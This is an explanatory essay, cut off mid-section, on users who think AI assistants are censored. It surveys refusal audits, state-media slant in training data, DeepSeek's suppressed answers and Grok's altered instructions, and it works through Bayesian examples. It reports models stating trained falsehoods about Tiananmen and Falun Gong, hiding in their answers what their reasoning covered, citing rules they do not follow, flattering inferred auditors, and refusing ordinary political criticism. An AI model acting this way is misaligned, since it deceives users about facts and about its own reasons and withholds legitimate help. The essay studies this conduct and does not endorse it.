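# How AI assistants should respond to users who think the assistant is censored

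## What users mean when they call an assistant censored

Some users, when an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek contradicts what they already believe, say that a company or government has forbidden it to tell the truth. Evidence offered after that may still change their minds, or they may see it as another sign of censorship.

Suppose a user writes that NASA staged the Apollo moon landings on Earth, because the flag in the photographs seems to wave where there is no wind. The assistant disagrees, explaining that a horizontal rod along the top edge held the flag out and that a hoax would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over fifty years. OpenAI's models used both arguments with real believers in the experiments in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). The user answers, "You have to say that. You're not allowed to say anything else."

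The user has now made two claims. The first, that NASA staged the landings, is the *disputed claim*, a claim about the world on which the user and assistant disagree. The second, that the assistant isn't allowed to say so, is the *censorship claim*, which holds that something prevents the assistant from telling the truth about the subject. The two claims need different evidence. A photograph of the flag's rod is evidence about Apollo, but not about what a software company permits its product to say.

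The disputed claim in this case is also a conspiracy belief. Costello and colleagues define conspiracy theories as explanations of important events as "secret, malevolent plots by powerful actors", and a conspiracy belief is acceptance of such an explanation. Such a belief can be true under this definition, and the same researchers note that some conspiracies are real. A *correction* is a statement that something a person believes is false or unsupported, usually with reasons. The assistant's remarks about the rod and the secret are a correction.

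Real users do respond to corrections this way. When Costello and colleagues asked participants who had not changed their minds why, some complained that the AI gave no sources, and often added that it was biased toward an "official story". *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbots that urged Reddit users who had posted toxic comments to write more civilly. One user called the approach gaslighting, and another thought the bot existed to enforce "namby-pamby speech patterns".

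But people also say "censorship" when they don't suspect a hidden truth. *Technically Love* (2026) examines Reddit posts about chatbot romances, where the word refers to filters that delete love scenes. The women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried that chatbots might withhold information about abortion and contraction in some states, a practical fear that requires no conspiracy theory. In the user survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), censorship and hallucination (the invention of facts) were the two most common themes among 170 written complaints about chat assistants, though the count is rough because the researchers coded the answers without an independent check. Still, an assistant that treated every mention of censorship as a sign of conspiracy belief would misread many of its users.

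### Either claim can be true without the other

In the Apollo example, both claims are probably false. The landings took place, and nobody has to order a model to say so when most of the text it learned from describes them as real.

A user can also be right about both the facts and the censorship. When asked about the cultural traditions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China's Xinjiang region, the Chinese model Qwen3 answered that the government had always protected those traditions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) gives that answer as an example of a falsehood that comes from censorship training. A user who objected that the state had restricted the traditions, and that the model was not free to say so, would have been right on both points.

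Suppose a user tells the same model that actors played the protesters in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The model's restrictions on that subject are real, but the claim is still false. A restriction is not by itself evidence for any particular account of what the assistant conceals. In the remaining and most ordinary case, the user's claim is true but censorship isn't the reason the assistant denies it. For example, an assistant that has no web search and whose training text ends in the spring may dispute a cover-up that came to light in the autumn, simply because it doesn't know about it.

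These possibilities occur in practice. Costello and colleagues had a web-searching language model judge the beliefs that participants named in two experiments. It labelled 70.2% of them false or mostly false in one experiment and 73.4% in the other, so roughly a quarter of the participants held a belief that it judged partly true, plausible or mostly true. A suspicious user would be unlikely to accept a language model's judgment, however. How often the censorship claim is true depends heavily on the assistant. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found that models from China refused substantially more often than models from elsewhere.

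### How an assistant's answers are shaped

An assistant is built around a large language model, a program that continues a text piece by piece using probabilities it has learned. People can influence the assistant's answers at four points.

The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, and the model cannot supply what that text lacks unless someone adds it later. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, cite a newspaper investigation which reported that Chinese companies remove material matching a list of politically problematic keywords. Slant can also enter without any decision by the developer. Waight and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, compared models' answers across languages and found them more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with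 less press freedom.

The developer then trains the model further toward answers that human raters prefer or that follow a set of written principles. Most of an assistant's manners come from this stage, and so do many of its *refusals*, the replies in which it declines to answer. Ball and Hackemann write that China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

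The operator, the company that runs the finished product, then adds its own instructions before each conversation, and users normally don't see them. Finally, separate filter programs may check the model's input and output. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) reports that such filters in the official app of the Chinese company DeepSeek cut off or overwrite answers about Tiananmen or the status of Taiwan.

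After a model first learns from text, further training changes the same numerical weights that hold its knowledge and skills, so no untouched model remains underneath. The model was not neutral before that training either, because the original text had its own omissions and norms. Many people still picture a censored assistant as a neutral mind with a gag over its mouth, which Lin counts among the common misconceptions. Some assistants do have filters outside the model, and an operator can remove those. DeepSeek's R1 is censored partly in its weights and partly in the app. Lin observes that when a model's weights are not public, outsiders cannot tell which restrictions come from the weights and which come from filters.

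Ball and Hackemann start from a dictionary definition of censorship, in which an authority limits the ideas that people may express and keeps communications from the public because of the ideas they contain. They note that developers can use the same technique to make a model withhold bomb-making instructions or historical facts, so identifying censorship requires looking at who decided what, and for whose benefit. They count a use of the technique as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or when it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at users' expense. Companies can come under suspicion as well as governments. Ball and Hackemann report that Elon Musk publicly announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with in Grok, his own company's model, and that its tone soon shifted.

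*R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025) also distinguishes restrictions that virtually all major models share from "local" censorship, which reflects the policies or ideology of one developer or the institutions behind it. The Apollo user has local censorship in mind. It can occur at any of the four points, and it is fair to call an assistant censored when someone with power over it has decided that it must not state certain facts or opinions because of their content. One-sided training text that nobody selected for its slant is a different defect, although where a state controls the newspapers, the text was censored before the developer collected it. A refusal to explain bomb-making fits the dictionary definition of censorship well enough, but it gives no reason to think that the same assistant conceals anything about the moon.

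### Three accusations in one sentence

A user who tells an assistant "You're not allowed to say anything else" may have any of three different suspicions. The mildest is that the assistant has learned a slanted picture of the world. The user may reason that NASA and the newspapers wrote the record, and that a model that learned from it will repeat it in good faith. Psychologists call this belief about a source *knowledge bias*. Waight and colleagues' work on state media shows that models can acquire a slant in this way.

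A user may instead think that the assistant knows something but isn't allowed to say it. This is a belief in *reporting bias*, that a source is unwilling or unable to tell what it knows. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels et al., 2025) distinguishes two forms of censorship. In "hard" censorship, the model refuses or answers off topic. In "soft" censorship, it answers but leaves out notable elements. Users notice a refusal at once, but they can detect an omission only if they already know what is missing, so it is also easier to imagine one that isn't there.

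The most serious accusation is that the assistant lies under orders. This is also reporting bias, but here the assistant says something false when it could have stayed silent. Casademunt and colleagues found something close to this in Qwen3 models, which often made false statements about Tiananmen or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong but occasionally answered the same questions correctly. The occasional correct answers indicate that the model has the knowledge and that training suppresses it. Saying that a program "knows" the truth or "lies" about it need not mean more than this. The finding also limits the reassurance Lin's argument offers developers, because even if a model has no neutral core, it can contain a true answer that it seldom gives.

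The Apollo user's wording suggests withholding, but the assistant argued for the landings rather than falling silent or changing the subject. If the user is right about the censorship, the assistant must either be misinformed or be saying what it has reason to reject. People who make the accusation during a heated argument seldom decide which they mean, though the difference affects what they can still believe. Someone who suspects only withholding can still trust whatever the assistant does say. If they suspect it of lying under orders, they treat it as a *captured source*, one whose statements an interested party controls, and have no reason to accept its word on the subject. A person who suspects a slanted picture may accept that the assistant is sincere but doubt the books it learned from, in which case assurances of honesty don't address the doubt.

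### What happens when a speaker defies the expected bias

The two terms come from research on human speakers. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the set-up of an experiment that Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published in 1978. Participants learned about a small town in the American West whose main company had to change how it disposed of its waste. A thorough change would endanger the company's finances, and a gradual one might permanently pollute the local river. The researchers worded the case so that participants began neutral. The speaker was a lawyer running for mayor, and his campaign speech always favored protecting the river.

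The researchers led participants to expect knowledge bias by telling them that the lawyer had past ties either to environmental groups or to industry. They led participants to expect reporting bias by describing his audience, which was either the company's workers or a group of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism. Participants expected an environmentalist to defend the river, and they expected a candidate to defend it in front of environmentalists and tourism businesses. They did not expect a man from industry to defend it, or a candidate to do so in front of the company's workers.

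Speakers were less persuasive when they confirmed the bias participants expected than when they defied it, whichever bias it was. Participants thought the lawyer with the environmental past was sincere but had a distorted view of the matter. They thought the lawyer who told his audience what it wanted to hear was insincere. Wood's explanation is that listeners look for the cause of what a speaker says, and when his background or audience can't account for it, the facts of the case are the most likely remaining cause.

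An assistant that defends the Apollo landings is in the same position as the environmentalist lawyer. The user predicted the defense, so it carries little weight with them, however good the point about the rod. The comparison is imperfect because the participants had no prior view of the river, while the user has a firm one about the moon landings. Wood's own experiment partly addresses this difference. She gave 288 women students an interview in which a young man argued against their opinion on restricting pornography on campus. Those who expected him to take the opposite position, because of his known views on free speech, found him less biased and moved further toward his view, whether he stated it moderately or strongly. The effect on opinion was small and only marginally significant. These readers also remembered fewer of his arguments, perhaps because he seemed independent and they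 felt less need to weigh what he said.

However, surprising readers doesn't always earn their trust. In *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001), 66 students read the opening of an essay about who should receive a scholarship. A finalist who recommended somebody else seemed more trustworthy for it. A Black student who recommended the children of alumni over minority students surprised the readers but didn't seem more trustworthy, perhaps because going against one's own group can look like disloyalty. Nobody in these experiments judged a machine, but if the pattern carries over, an unexpected admission from an assistant should impress a suspicious user most when it plainly goes against the interests of the assistant's maker.

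### The 0–100 belief scale

Later experiments with AI dialogues measure belief in a disputed claim on a scale from 0 to 100. In the procedure of Costello and colleagues, participants describe a conspiracy theory they find convincing and explain why. A language model condenses the description into one statement, and participants use a slider to rate their confidence that it is true, from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). They rate the same statement again after the conversation, and the difference is the change in belief. The analysis includes only people who start at 50 or above; in the first of the two 2026 experiments, they started at 81.8 on average. A drop from 80 to 60 is large by the standards of this research, but someone who ends at 60 still thinks the theory is more likely true than false.

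The slider does not measure whether participants thought the assistant was censored. On a separate seven-point item, they rated how far they trusted "new AI technologies like ChatGPT", but a person can trust the technology in general and still think it has been told what to say about Apollo. In these experiments, the researchers discovered the suspicion of an official story only because they asked unpersuaded participants to explain themselves in their own words.

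## How many users suspect assistants, and how often they are right

Many Americans distrust AI as a source of political information, though pollsters have seldom asked them why. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 57% of US voters trusted AI "not very much" or "not at all" to give accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. In a survey of 2,954 Americans reported in Shin's *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (2026), only 12% trusted political information from chatbots most of the time or just about always, and more than half almost never did. Distrust has not grown much lately. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 27% of adults thought they could hardly ever trust AI-generated information, up from 24% a year earlier.

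The Center Square asked about accuracy and bias in a single question, so its 57% includes people who doubt only one of them. YouGov (2026) asked about them separately. It found that 47% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, while 45% trusted it little or not at all. For "unbiased decisions", the figures were 32% and 56%. At least 15% of respondents therefore trusted AI's accuracy without trusting it to be unbiased, although the word "decisions" could have made them think of hiring or lending. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only one in five people said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

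Polls give an assistant little reason to guess from a user's politics whether the user suspects it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) asked whether chatbots answer political questions fairly, and found Republicans generally warier than Democrats, though most people in both parties weren't sure. More recent polls show little of that gap. In Shin's survey, about one in ten people trusted chatbots whatever their party, while more than half of Democrats and only about a quarter of Republicans trusted traditional media. The Center Square reports that 39% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats trust AI "a great deal", but these figures are so high that they probably combine two answer options. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked about AI companies, and found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI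 responsibly. The questions in these polls differ too much to show a trend.

People can also distrust a chatbot for many reasons other than censorship, such as its having invented a court case. None of these polls measured how many people believe that a company or government prevents assistants from telling the truth. FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) measured a different worry about censorship, that officials would use AI laws to stifle their critics.

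The closest figure comes from *Beyond Benchmarks*, where 26 of the 170 written complaints (about 15%) named censorship. The researchers recruited mainly on Reddit and through professional networks, and four-fifths of the respondents used a chatbot daily, so the figure doesn't represent the general public. It also counts anyone annoyed by a filter. Some users evidently choose an assistant for its content policy, since that was what drew people to Grok.

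In interviews with more than fifty regular users in the United States and India, however, most considered chatbots unbiased and distrusted the news media instead, according to the Media Research Center (2026), a conservative watchdog that disputes the users' judgment. The share of users who believe the censorship claim is therefore unknown, and 57% is probably far too high.

### Refusals to criticise governments

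Researchers can more easily study whether such users are right, because they can put the same request to a model many times and count the answers. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews decisions about content on Meta's platforms, did this for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) with ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

The study used seven requests. Two asked for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, and two asked for text justifying or satirising violence. Each request was made about four leaders or institutions in each of ten places and repeated five times, and the study collected 13,524 usable answers. Five of the places, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticising those in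 power. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, either have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places, and 14% of those about the permissive ones. They showed no such gap on the opinion questions, where they refused 41% of the time for both groups, or on violence, where they refused more than 90% of the time. Refusal rates for flyers and limericks also varied widely between products. Grok 4 Fast never refused to write a flyer or limerick. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none about the permissive places and 30% about the restrictive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% about the permissive places and 59% about the restrictive ones.

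A user in Brisbane who can't get a flyer against the Saudi crown prince, and complains that the assistant isn't allowed to criticise him, has therefore noticed a real pattern. That pattern supports the accusation of withholding, though what the models withheld was help with a task. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, but it answered no when asked whether a user should support the Chinese Communist Party, and listed human rights abuses in Xinjiang and Tibet in its reasoning. A model can thus refuse to write propaganda against a government and still state the facts that the propaganda would use.

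The Board examined only outputs and says it cannot determine the cause. Possible causes include biases in the training text, later training toward cautious answers, and deliberate restrictions. Some of its results suggest that simple obedience to foreign law is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests to criticize Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places, even though Taiwan's authorities do not punish such criticism. Perhaps the model had learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject. Claude Opus 4 refused nearly half the requests even when they concerned Chile, Japan, Britain and the United States, which looks more like a general reluctance to write political attacks.

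Concern for protesters may also have influenced the models' answers. When models said there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. It's hard to tell from the answers alone whether a model is protecting protesters or the government.

The audit's researchers wrote only in English, queried the models from Australia and switched off the cloud hosts' extra filters, so their figures don't measure what people see in a phone app or in Bangkok. Refusal rates go out of date as developers replace their models, and the Board does not claim that its results hold for later versions.

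### Slant absorbed from state media

A model can favor a government without refusing anything. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (published in *Nature* in May 2026) traces one way this happens. The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text of the kind developers use to train models. They looked for long passages shared with newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government, or with news from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copies.

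To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, a model with public weights, additional training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's description of China changed from an autocracy to a democratic country.

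The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared a model's answers in two languages. A model answering in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese text, so if state media has influenced it, its Chinese answers should be more favourable to the state. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in English and Chinese, translated the answers into a single language and removed the labels. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time when the subject wasn't China. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) gives an example. Asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said that China is not generally considered one.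 Asked in Chinese, it said that the answer depends on how you define democracy.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the researchers later repeated the work on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their article in Good Authority, reports that the link between a country's press freedom and the slant of answers in its language also holds for GPT-5.5.

This is good evidence for the mildest accusation, that an assistant has learned a slanted picture of the world. It doesn't support the accusation "You're not allowed to say that", and the researchers report no evidence that governments were trying to influence models. The link between public text and commercial products is also partly inferred, because companies don't disclose their training data and Chinese writing about China may be more favourable for reasons other than state control.

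In a smaller study of vaccine schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies also shape models' answers. A user who says that an assistant is repeating the health ministry's vaccine advice may well be right, but that advice may also be correct.

### What DeepSeek leaves out

The case for deliberate withholding is stronger for some Chinese models. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 writes before answering with its final answers. They asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. For 12 topics, the model returned an error message or nothing. For another 72, the reasoning discussed the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's key words. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to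 Chinese politics, such as the Maui wildfires.

The two forms of suppression together affected 13% of the topics, which were chosen because the authorities had censored articles about them. The measure catches only the crudest omissions, so it would not count an answer that names the topic and then praises the government's handling of it. Qiu and colleagues found that, compared with what another DeepSeek model wrote from the same reasoning, the original answers played down government accountability and civic mobilisation and occasionally added language close to state propaganda. Other audits count omissions as well as refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* does so in all six official languages of the United Nations, to see whether a model's treatment of a politician depends on the language of the question.

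In the Oversight Board's data, DeepSeek-V3 gave 60 clear opinions about China's leaders and institutions, and all 60 favoured them. DeepSeek-R1 favoured them in 84% of its answers but favoured Turkey's in only 2%, so it doesn't simply favour every government. The Board reached both models through American cloud services, so the filters in DeepSeek's own app can't explain these answers.

A user who tells DeepSeek that it is censored about Chinese politics is therefore probably right, and the omissions fit the view that it withholds information better than the view that it only learned a slanted account. The audits still don't show who decided on the suppression. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether it comes from the training text, later training or a filter, and a model that mentions a topic in its reasoning doesn't necessarily know the truth about it. The results also don't extend to other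 subjects. The same audit found no suppression under the headings of technology and science or the environment.

### Instructions that steered answers

Audits infer steering from patterns of answers, but companies have sometimes admitted it. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this and blamed an employee who had added the line without approval. Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to its instructions. Waight and colleagues cite xAI's acknowledgment of such a change as an example of direct control by a developer.

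They also cite Google, which in 2024 stopped its Gemini assistant from generating images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures, including black Founding Fathers and female popes. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later episode at xAI, in which Musk promised to make Grok politically neutral but pushed through hasty changes that led it to adopt a "MechaHitler" persona.

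An instruction is better evidence of intent than any refusal rate, because a person had to write it. It can still be unclear whose intent the instruction reveals. xAI, for example, said that an employee had acted alone. Someone who remembers the instruction about Musk has good reason to doubt what Grok says about him, but much less reason to doubt what it says about Apollo.

### Claims of political slant

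American conservatives often say that assistants lean left. The Media Research Center complains that ChatGPT denied on four consecutive days in December 2025 that anyone had assassinated the activist Charlie Kirk, who was killed that September. The denials were false, but outdated training text could explain them. The Federal Trade Commission took up the complaint of bias in July 2026, when it proposed a policy statement against companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answer to factual questions (Calvert, 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). Calvert considers the claim that companies do this speculative, but sees a real problem in the Oversight Board's findings.

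Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports an opposing worry, that a few companies with close ties to the Trump administration now control the major products. It also raises the question of whether chatbots have shifted in response to changing politics in Washington.

On opinion questions, the measurements mostly support the conservative complaint that assistants lean left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put questions from the Pew Research Center's national panel to six models. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57–63% of the 1,540 questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 that divide the parties most. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), every model's answers to a large voter survey placed it on the Democratic side, including Grok, the most conservative. *Prioritize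 Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which ordinary users rated models' answers on American politics and perceived a leftward slant throughout.

The size of the measured slant depends a good deal on the test. Many audits use the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on a left–right and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) warns that a single run is unreliable because a model's position changes between runs. The models it tested scored near the center by default and gave much the same answers when told to act as centrists. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) objects that such tests force a model to pick from listed answers, something users rarely ask of it. It therefore adds other measures, such as how closely a model's wording resembles that of Republican or Democratic members of Congress.

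Sycophancy is a more awkward problem for all of these tests. Models tend to adjust their answers to whatever they can infer about the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that answers shifted a long way when models were told the questioner was a conservative Republican. An audit may thus partly measure how a model answers the sort of person who audits models, and a conservative who mentions their politics may get rather different answers.

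Like the findings on state media, these support a suspicion of slant but don't show whether the slant came from the training text, the human raters or a company's wishes. They also concern opinions on issues such as abortion and gun control, so a model that sounds like a Democrat on gun control may still be accurate about the number of gun deaths.

### Why an assistant's denial is weak evidence

An assistant cannot reliably tell a user whether it is censored, because a model has no record of its own training. It generates statements about its restrictions the same way it generates any other statement, from the patterns it learned and the text in its context. That context may include the operator's instructions, so the assistant can sometimes report those correctly. It cannot detect a separate filter that deletes its answer afterward.

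The Oversight Board found models citing rules that they didn't follow. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey and said it couldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country". It wrote the flyer in all five attempts when the target was Donald Trump or King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro told a user who wanted a flyer about Xi Jinping that it did not attack specific world leaders, but it also wrote all five flyers against Trump. As far as the Board could tell, no such rules existed. The Board concludes that the reasons a model gives "are not a reliable explanation" of its behaviour and warns that models give them with great confidence.

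Some explanations may still be correct. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it couldn't violate Thailand's laws against insulting the king, and it refused most requests for flyers against him. But users can't tell from the explanation alone whether it gives the real cause.

An assistant's claims of neutrality can also be unreliable. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* notes that ChatGPT, when asked directly, says it holds no political views, though many studies have found that its answers lean left. More seriously, a developer who can train a model to make false statements about Falun Gong, as happened with Qwen3, could presumably also train it to deny its restrictions.

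An assistant's admission that it is censored is hardly better evidence than its denial. The Media Research Center says that chatbots sometimes "admit to risky bias" and quotes Microsoft's Copilot agreeing that automation could put pressure on free expression, but the question Copilot was answering had already suggested a threat to free speech. Models readily adapt to the person asking, so a user who insists that an assistant is censored may eventually get it to agree, whether or not it is.

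An unrestricted assistant would say "I am not censored", but so would a restricted one that had learned to deny it, so the statement is almost no evidence either way. Better evidence has to come from outside the conversation, and companies hold much of it. The Oversight Board wants them to publish the requests they receive from governments and to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer.

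## How evidence from a distrusted source should change a belief

A user who can't find out from the assistant whether it is censored still has to decide how to interpret its answers about the moon. If they express their suspicions as probabilities, they can use probability theory to calculate how much each answer should change their belief. The amount depends on how they would expect the assistant to behave if their claim were true and if it were false.

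The rule for such changes, Bayes' rule, is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a belief of 70% means odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1. On learning something new, a person multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false:

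new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the belief, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged, however striking the observation seems.

### A bare denial

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a user thinks there is a 70% chance that NASA staged the moon landings. An assistant is *muzzled* if it must deny this claim whether or not it is true, and *free* otherwise. The user thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant is muzzled if NASA staged the landings. If the landings were real, they think the chance is 50%, since a company might want to keep its product away from conspiracy theories either way.

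Suppose a censored assistant always denies the claim that the moon landings were faked, while an uncensored one reports what it has learned and is sometimes wrong. The uncensored assistant denies the claim 10% of the time if it is true and 90% of the time if it is false. The assistant now says that the landings were real and gives no evidence.

| Possibility | Probability before the denial | Chance of a denial | Product |
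|---|---|---|---|
| Staged, assistant muzzled | 63% | 100% | 63% |
| Staged, assistant free | 7% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Real, assistant muzzled | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| Real, assistant free | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |

The products add up to 92.2%, which is how likely the user thought a denial was. The two "staged" rows make up 63.7 of the 92.2 points, so belief in the disputed claim falls from 70% to about 69%. The two "muzzled" rows make up 78 points, so belief that the assistant is muzzled rises from 78% to about 85%. The odds form gives the same result for the disputed claim. A denial is 91% likely if the claim is true and 95% likely if it is false, a ratio of about 0.96, so the odds barely change.

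For a user with no suspicion at all, the ratio for the same denial is 10 to 90, so belief drops from 70% to about 21%. Both users reason correctly given their starting assumptions.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a paper in economic theory, makes a general version of this point. It examines when someone who seems to break Bayes' rule could be following it while doubting that the source works as described. A source sends a message along with an account of its own reliability, and the listener decides how much of that account to accept. After a surprising message, the listener may give more weight to a different account, under which the message was more likely. So someone who sees only that the Apollo user's belief barely changed can't conclude that the user ignored the evidence. The paper adds that this charitable explanation may have consequences that further data could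 test, and that theorists should spell them out.

The example is about reporting bias, but a user who suspects knowledge bias reaches a similar conclusion, because they would expect the assistant to sincerely deny the claim even if it were true.

This user also thinks muzzling is more common when there is something to hide, so whether the assistant is muzzled is itself evidence about the moon. If a completely reliable audit showed that the assistant was not muzzled, only the second and fourth rows would remain, and the user's belief would drop to about 5%. If the audit showed that it was muzzled, the belief would rise to about 81%. A different user might assume that companies muzzle their products on embarrassing subjects whatever the truth is, and proof of muzzling would leave that user's belief at 70%.

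### Evidence that the user can check

Suppose the user then checks newspapers from 1969 to see whether the Soviet Union, which had strong reason to expose a fake, disputed the landings at the time, and finds that it did not. Before looking, the user had put the chance of this at 20% if NASA staged the landings, since the Soviets might have been fooled or paid off, and at 80% if the landings were real, since the Soviets might have claimed fraud anyway. The ratio is 20 to 80, or one quarter, and it doesn't depend on whether the assistant is censored, because the assistant played no part in the search. The user's belief that the landings were staged falls from 69% to about 36%.

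The user's suspicion that the assistant is censored also falls, from 85% to about 69%, even though nobody has said anything about the assistant. The user thought censorship was more likely if the landings were fake, so when the hoax becomes less likely, censorship does too. With these numbers, evidence about the moon lowers the suspicion, while the assistant's bare denial raises it.

The result changes if the assistant chooses the evidence. There are thousands of facts about Apollo, and some would seem to count against even a successful hoax. Suppose a muzzled assistant keeps searching for evidence against the hoax claim, and finds some 70% of the time if the claim is true and 90% of the time if it is false. A free assistant doesn't search this way, so its chances stay at 20% and 80%. If the user checks the evidence they receive and finds it accurate, their belief in the claim falls only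 to about 64.5%, and their suspicion that the assistant is muzzled stays at about 84%.

Even if this is the same item that lowered the user's belief to 36%, it is now much weaker evidence, because the user can check the item but not the search that produced it. A suspicious user who calls accurate evidence "cherry-picked" may therefore be reasoning well. Evidence counts for more when the user decides what to look up before anyone knows the answer. The flag in the Apollo photographs partly meets this condition, since the user raised it. But the rod along the flag's top edge only removes a reason to believe in a hoax. It doesn't show that the landing was real, since a film crew could have used a rod too.

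### When a denial makes the user more certain

A denial can also raise belief in the disputed claim. Let *a* be the user's probability that the assistant is muzzled if the claim is true, and *b* the probability that it is muzzled if the claim is false. With the free assistant's error rates unchanged, the chances of a denial are:

if the claim is true: a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.9a

if the claim is false: b + 0.9(1 − b) = 0.9 + 0.1b

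The denial raises belief when the first is larger than the second, which simplifies to 9*a* − *b* > 8. A user who puts *a* at 90% becomes more certain of the hoax only if they put *b* below 10%, which means thinking that companies almost always censor assistants when there is a hoax to hide and hardly ever do so otherwise. If *a* is below about 89%, no value of *b* satisfies the condition. The condition loosens quickly as *a* approaches 100%, and when *a* is 95%, any *b* below 55% is enough.

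The increase is always small in this example, because almost any assistant would deny a false claim, so a denial can't be much more likely when the claim is true. The increase is largest for a user who is sure that the assistant is muzzled if the claim is true and free if it is false. The ratio is then 100 to 90, and belief rises from 70% to about 72%. If a user's confidence jumps after a bare denial, they have either learned something else from it, such as that the answer was evasive, or overreacted. Psychologists call a rise in belief after a correction a backfire effect, and experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

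*The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (2013) describes the same reversal in a model of elections. Biased sources plan their reports to influence trusting voters, and suspicious voters take that planning into account. A report that lowers a trusting voter's support for a candidate can raise a suspicious voter's support if she thinks the source wants a different winner and is trying to deceive. Suspicious voters in the model can also act on reports from a partisan who shares their preferences as if they trusted the source, even when the reports are deceptive. Users who distrust one assistant may therefore put a lot of trust in another that seems to be on their side.

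The effect of a refusal has to be calculated separately from that of a denial, because here censorship would keep the assistant from answering instead of making it deny the claim. Suppose the user expects a refusal 60% of the time if NASA staged the moon landings and 20% of the time if it didn't. A refusal then triples the odds that the landings were staged, from 2.33 to 7, and raises the user's belief from 70% to about 88%. The user expected a denial either way, but can't as readily explain why the assistant would refuse to discuss a subject it could easily discuss. If they knew that the assistant declined a whole category of questions regardless of the answers, the two percentages would be nearly equal and the refusal would barely change their belief.

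### "My opponents will tell you"

Some users have heard warnings that the assistant will contradict them. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this kind of warning *evidential preemption*. Its basic form is "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". The television host Bill O'Reilly used it in 2015, when he told viewers how President Obama would explain falling wages and then gave his own explanation.

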